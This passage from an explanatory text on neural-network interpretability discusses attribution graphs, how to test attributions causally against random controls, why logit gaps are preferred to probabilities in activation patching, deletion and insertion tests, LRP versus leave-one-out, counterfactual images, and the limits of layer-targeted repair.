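One has to split the model's states into features to learn what the evidence represented. Many attribution graphs do this with transcoders. A transcoder approximates one MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The nodes of these graphs are the active features, the input tokens and the output logits.

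*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) used such graphs to study wrong steps in arithmetic. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7, and ended with 105. The right answer is 147.

The wrong step began with "Multiply" instead of "Add", so the error was again a choice between two tokens. In the graph, Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added first and reached 147. This feature acts late in the computation, so it explains why the model wrote "Multiply" but not why the feature was active before the addition was finished.

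They also asked whether wrong steps generally have recognizable graphs. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the step was wrong.

| Task | AUROC of the best other method | AUROC of the graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 |
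| School mathematics in words | 0.626 | 0.702 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the output probabilities lack. But a classifier that uses this information would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. If its threshold were set to catch 95% of the errors, it would flag about 11 wrong steps in every 1,000, along with about 370 correct ones. The signs of an error also depended on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on the word problems, worse than a simple measure computed from the logits.

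Tracing with transcoders takes much more compute than the other traces, and a different model would need new transcoders. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP in the model, using 10 billion tokens and 32 H200 GPUs, and they describe their method as too computationally intensive for practical use.

Transcoders also imitate the MLPs imperfectly. Zhao and colleagues analyzed a model whose MLPs had been replaced with transcoders, and it may not make exactly the same mistakes as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes correcting for this by adding the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's output back in as an error node. The model's outputs then match the original's, but only for the input used to compute those differences, and nobody can say what an error node represents. *CodeCircuit* (2026) adds up the influence of these nodes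 to estimate roughly how much of the computation remains unexplained.

The graph in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also holds fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. It can show what information attention carried to the wrong token, but not why attention drew on those earlier tokens. If the copying in the tonic example happened because the model attended to the wrong part of the prompt, a graph of this kind would not explain why it attended there.

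## Testing whether the explanation is right

If the snow really added 1.5 to the fox's lead over the cat, then taking the snow out of the photograph should cut the lead by 1.5. Every attribution of a logit gap implies predictions like this, and one can test them in four steps:

1. Use the attribution to predict the gap without the feature.
2. Remove or alter the feature, in the image or inside the network.
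3. Run the model again and measure the gap.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen features of equal size, and compare.

The prediction has to come before the measurement, so that the measurement can prove it wrong. The contributions worked out earlier for the cat photograph give the following predictions.

| Feature removed | Predicted gap (fox minus cat) | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | Fox |
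| Snowy background | 0.7 | Fox |
| Pointed muzzle | −2.5 | Cat |
| Stripes | 6.2 | Fox |
| Fur | 2.2 | Fox |

The last row shows why one should record the logits as well as the gap. Removing the fur lowers both logits by 8.0, to 6.2 for fox and 4.0 for cat, so the gap between them stays the same. But if the dog logit of 10.1 didn't depend on fur, the model would now predict dog.

In a real network the match is only approximate, because covering the snow also changes the animal's outline and whatever later layers compute from it. A measured gap of 0.9 would support the attribution, while a gap of 2.1 would mean the snow hardly mattered, even if the heatmap marked it brightly.

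### Comparing with random removals

Covering a large part of a photograph disturbs the network, which may shrink the gap even if the covered part didn't cause the error. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that damage of any kind tends to make a model's outputs more even. If the model was confident in a wrong answer, this lowers the wrong answer relative to the right one, so the damage can appear to have removed the cause of the error.

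Removing any large patch of the picture might lower the logit gap, so removing the snow should be compared with removing random patches. If the snow covers 30% of the picture, each random patch should also cover 30% and be filled in the same way. One random patch isn't enough, because it may happen to cover the animal's muzzle. With 19 random patches, removing the snow would have only a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the gap more than all of them if the snow were no different from a random patch.

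Interventions inside a network also need controls. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares the effect of replacing chosen directions in a language model's activations against two controls, a random vector of the same length and a random set of directions at right angles to the chosen ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends replacing unrelated internal states as a check.

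### Decisive features and contributing features

The snow contributed to the error but wasn't decisive, because the model would have answered fox without it. The muzzle was decisive. Whether a feature is decisive depends on the rest of the photograph, as two variations show. In the first, the constant favors cat by 1.2, which narrows fox's lead over cat. In the second, the stripes are faint and count against fox by only 0.5.

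| Photograph | Gap | Without snow | Without muzzle | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer call | 1.0 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
| Original example | 2.2 | 0.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Faint stripes | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The snow adds 1.5 in all three cases. In the closer call, removing either the snow or the muzzle corrects the answer, so "the snow caused the error" and "the muzzle caused the error" are equally well supported. With faint stripes, removing only one of them doesn't correct the answer, so only the two together explain the error.

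It is therefore better not to name "the cause" of an error. "The snow added 1.5 to the fox's lead, and without it the model would still have predicted fox" is longer but can't mislead in the same way. Percentages don't help much either. The snow makes up 68% of the original gap and the muzzle 214%, because the stripes cancel most of what the snow and muzzle add.

#### Features that work together

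These calculations assume that each feature's contribution stays the same when another disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple arrangements in which it doesn't.

Covering parts of an image one at a time can misstate how much each part matters. If an internal feature of the network responds fully to either a pointed muzzle or a bushy tail, covering only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the feature instead responds only to snow and a pale coat together, covering either one removes its whole contribution, so adding the two effects counts that contribution twice.

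To tell these apart, it helps to add the suspected feature to a photograph of the same cat that the model classifies correctly, and check whether the answer becomes fox. This tests whether the feature is enough to produce the error, while removal tests whether the error needed it. Adding either the muzzle or the tail would have an effect, although removing either did not. Removing either the snow or the pale coat did have an effect, but adding only one of them would not.

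Networks can also compensate for a removed part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which other components restored about 70% of the logits lost when one component was disabled. If that happened with the muzzle, the gap would fall by only 1.4, to 0.8, and a feature that contributed 4.7 would look minor.

### Why to measure the gap and not the probability

Removing 1.5 logits from a gap of 2.2 lowers the probability of fox against cat from 90% to 67%. Removing the same 1.5 from a gap of 8 lowers the probability from 99.97% to 99.85%. The second drop is about 200 times smaller, so someone who measured probabilities would conclude that the snow was irrelevant to the more confident error.

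Changes in probability also understate the evidence for the right answer. In the original example, the muzzle and the stripes have similar-sized effects on the gap, 4.7 and 4.0. Removing the muzzle lowers the probability of fox by 82 percentage points, but removing the stripes raises it by only 10 because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Researchers have compared the two measures in activation patching, the replacement of an internal activation with one from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used three runs:

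1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as one that names the Colosseum instead.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one saved activation put back, and measure how far the output returns to "Paris".

When they measured logits, they expressed the result as a fraction of the difference between the first two runs. For the cat, suppose the gap is 2.2 for the misread photograph and −3.0 for a photograph of the same cat indoors. If putting one activation from the indoor photograph into the run on the misread one lowers the gap to 0.6, that activation accounts for 1.6 of the 5.2 difference, or 31%.

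Zhang and Nanda looked for the part of the prompt where GPT-2 XL, an older language model, recalls facts. They added up the effects of restoring activations at the subject's last token and divided the total by the sum for its middle tokens.

| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
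| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

If we measure the effect by probability, the last token looks like the main site of the computation. With the logit difference, the effect is spread much more evenly across tokens, and after random noise the middle tokens show the largest effect. Nobody knows the true answer, so the experiment shows that the choice of measure changes the result but not which measure is right.

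A second experiment gives a better reason to prefer logits. If John and Mary go to an office and John gives a book to someone, GPT-2 small can fill in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found two attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

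The missed head lowered the average probability of "Mary" by 0.022, short of the 0.027 required for detection. No head could have lowered it by more than 0.03, because it was only 0.03 after the corruption. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the probability to 0.0005, and then neither head was detectable from probability, though both were still detectable from the logit difference. The true class in a confident error is in the same position as "Mary", because its probability is already close to zero.

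Heimersheim and Nanda make the same recommendation, based partly on their own experience. They also warn against counting only whether the label changes, because one contributor among many can then look like the only one that mattered if it happens to push the result across the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the logit difference to the share of predictions that flip.

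Reporting probabilities as well can still be useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both measures because probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. For a single pair of classes, dividing each model's logit gap by its fitted temperature also makes the models comparable, without hiding the contributions to the gap.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Testing a whole heatmap requires more than one removal. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the two usual tests. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and measures how fast the probability of the target class falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image, adds the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the probability rises. Each test's score is the area under its probability curve, and a good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. *For Those Who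 Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two scores by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

Both tests normally use the probability, so they have the weakness just described. In a confident error, the deletion curve stays almost flat while the logit gap between the wrong and right classes shrinks from 8 to 4, and then it drops steeply. Its shape therefore depends mostly on the last few logits of the gap. It is easy to plot the gap itself instead.

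The main weakness is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. Greying out a third of a photograph's pixels does more than remove the fox's muzzle. If the fox's lead falls, the network may have lost the evidence, or it may be responding oddly to the grey patches. Zhang and Nanda saw something similar inside GPT-2 small. On ordinary sentences, the attention heads that copy a name gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise, the heads divided their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Swapping one name for another left the attention pattern intact, so they recommend realistic replacements.

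The values used to replace removed pixels can change which attribution method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six methods varied with these values.

A benchmark called ROAR trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the new network isn't the one whose prediction needed explaining. They also note that the shape of the removed region can itself carry information, as when a hole shaped like a pointed muzzle still looks like a muzzle. A later test, ROAD, fills in the removed pixels in a way meant to reduce this, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it for that reason.

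Their own benchmark avoids most of these problems because it replaces the planted triggers with the original pixels. They also measure both how far the wrong class's logit falls and how far the right one's recovers. A map that singles out fragile pixels could pass the first check and fail the second. Measuring both logits would also help with the cat photograph. If covering the muzzle lowers fox by 4.2 and cat by 4.0, it has mostly damaged the picture rather than removed evidence specific to fox.

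*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also argues that an altered image can produce the expected output through a different internal pathway from the original, and that insertion and deletion scores don't check for this. The concern is greater for methods that optimise their maps for these scores, as *Learn to Rank* and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* do.

For one photograph, the best replacement background is usually a realistic one, such as a lawn or a carpet. Trying several backgrounds also shows whether the effect comes from removing the snow or adding the carpet.

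### When two tests disagree

Leave-one-out is the most direct removal test. It scores each feature by the change in the output when that feature alone is missing:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per feature, so researchers often use faster methods instead. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that traced the wrong token in the tonic example. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP with leave-one-out.

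AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ in how they treat attention, which multiplies values from other tokens by softmax weights. AttnLRP gives half the credit to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values.

You et al. use the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show what can go wrong when a method splits credit equally between two factors.

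| Method | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The equal split gives different credits depending on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives the same credits in any order, but they add up to 72, three times the output of 24, because setting any one factor to zero removes the whole output. Leave-one-out therefore doesn't show how to divide the 24 among the three factors.

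They then tested both versions on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could work better in earlier layers.

One reason they suggest is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a straight line around its current inputs. When those inputs are large and similar, the attention weights look flat, but removing one input could change them a lot. The approximation misses this change, much as a probability's gradient misses what would happen if a confident model lost its main evidence.

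Because the tests disagree, calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without naming the test. Leave-one-out suits the question of what the network would predict without the snow. Insertion and deletion remove features in groups, which can reveal redundant evidence, but their results depend more on how the network handles heavily altered inputs. If a faster method suggests a few possible causes of a single error, testing only those with leave-one-out takes little computation.

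### Images on the other side of the boundary

A counterfactual method searches for a changed image that the model would classify differently, rather than removing a feature that someone has named. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Mirror-CFE. Its main illustration turns a handwritten 4 into an image that a network classifies as a 9. The paper also applies the method from 9 to 4, the direction needed for a 4 misclassified as a 9.

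The method works on the list of features just before the last layer and treats the boundary between 4 and 9 as a mirror. Chowdhury and colleagues move the features straight towards it, along the difference between the two classes' weights, and a number k records how far they have gone. At k = 0.5 the features lie on the mirror, and at k = 1 they reach their reflection behind it. The gap at each step is (1 − 2k) times the original gap. (The formula in the paper lacks a division by the length of the weight difference, so as printed it reaches the mirror at k = 0.5 only if that length is 1.)

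For the cat photograph, the steps would look like this.

| k | Gap (fox minus cat) | Probability of fox against cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 1 | −2.2 | 10% |

A second network, the generator, turns each set of features into an image. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained it only to produce images close to the originals, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They therefore trained it to keep the distances between images in proportion to the distances between their features.

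#### What the flip shows

The point where the label flips shows how little the features have to change for the other class to score higher, but not why the model gave its first answer. The shortest path to that point changes each feature in proportion to the difference between its weights for the two classes, even if the feature is absent from the photograph. A counterfactual for the cat might therefore strengthen the stripes instead of making the muzzle blunter. Either change would correct the label, but only the muzzle contributed to the mistake.

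The first image past the boundary can also fail to show a person anything useful. For digits, it showed small, sensible edits to the strokes. For clothing, it was adversarial, with changes too slight to mean anything to a person, except when the method turned a T-shirt into a pullover by adding sleeves. The blood-cell example was adversarial too. At k = 1, the changes became visible. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to detect adversarial images by blurring them and checking whether the new label survived. The label survived in 99% of cases for the first images of both clothing and blood cells, so this check evidently misses some of the adversarial images they identified by eye.

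They suggest that changes early in the transition are the most critical and that later ones are merely "good to have". There is some reason to doubt this, because their formula moves every feature at a constant rate from start to finish. The order in which changes appear must therefore come at least partly from the generator, whose mask covers more of the image as k grows.

A counterfactual is most useful for suggesting which features might have caused the misclassification. If the generated cat has a blunter muzzle and darker stripes than the photograph, one can make each change separately in the original and measure the logit gap. This is the same test used for a feature from a heatmap.

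### From diagnosis to repair

An explanation can pass all these tests without showing how to fix the model. Suppose we correct the cat photograph by weakening the muzzle's effect on the fox and cat logits until its contribution to the gap between them falls from 4.7 to just under 2.5, so that cat wins. The same change reduces fox's lead over cat by 2.2 in every photograph of a real fox with an equally pointed muzzle, and the model now mislabels as cats those where the lead was smaller than that.

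Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, reports a repair attempt that ran into this kind of trade-off. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, took the images it misclassified and measured the size of the loss gradient in each of seven groups of layers. He labeled the three groups with the largest gradients the "problem layers". He also matched common confusions to layers. For example, when the model classified a deer as a dog, he attributed the error to brown texture in the first layer. He called these explanations causal, though he didn't test them one by one.

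He then froze the rest of the network and retrained only the three problem groups for 30 passes through the data. This corrected 55 of 452 errors and introduced 49 new ones. On a second network, it corrected 62 of 453 errors and introduced 55 new ones.

An earlier version of the paper presented such results as evidence that the gradients show which layers to repair, but the third version withdraws that claim. There are only 35 ways to choose three of the seven groups, so Pasichnyk retrained every choice from the same starting point. The diagnosed choice came 11th, with a net gain of 7, so a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The best choice gained 18 and the worst lost 20. The top three choices all included a group that the diagnosis had ranked sixth.

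The gains were also less stable than they appeared in the original comparison. Another selection method had produced a net gain of 22, but that fell to 9 when Pasichnyk retrained the same three groups under the standard procedure. Even the best of the 35 raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Part of the difficulty may be that the network had little left to learn from its training images. After the first pass of the original repair, its training loss was 0.0018, so it already fitted them almost perfectly. Knowing which layers handle an error doesn't provide the examples needed to correct it. Collecting photographs of cats in snow might, and counting the errors corrected and introduced by training on them would test this.

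The gradients were of some use. Choices that included the top-ranked group gained 6.2 on average, while the others lost 1.4, and the three worst choices contained only lower-ranked groups. Pasichnyk concludes that the ranking reliably shows which layers to leave alone. That seems a little strong, given that the evidence comes from one network and the second-best choice included two of the three lowest-ranked groups.
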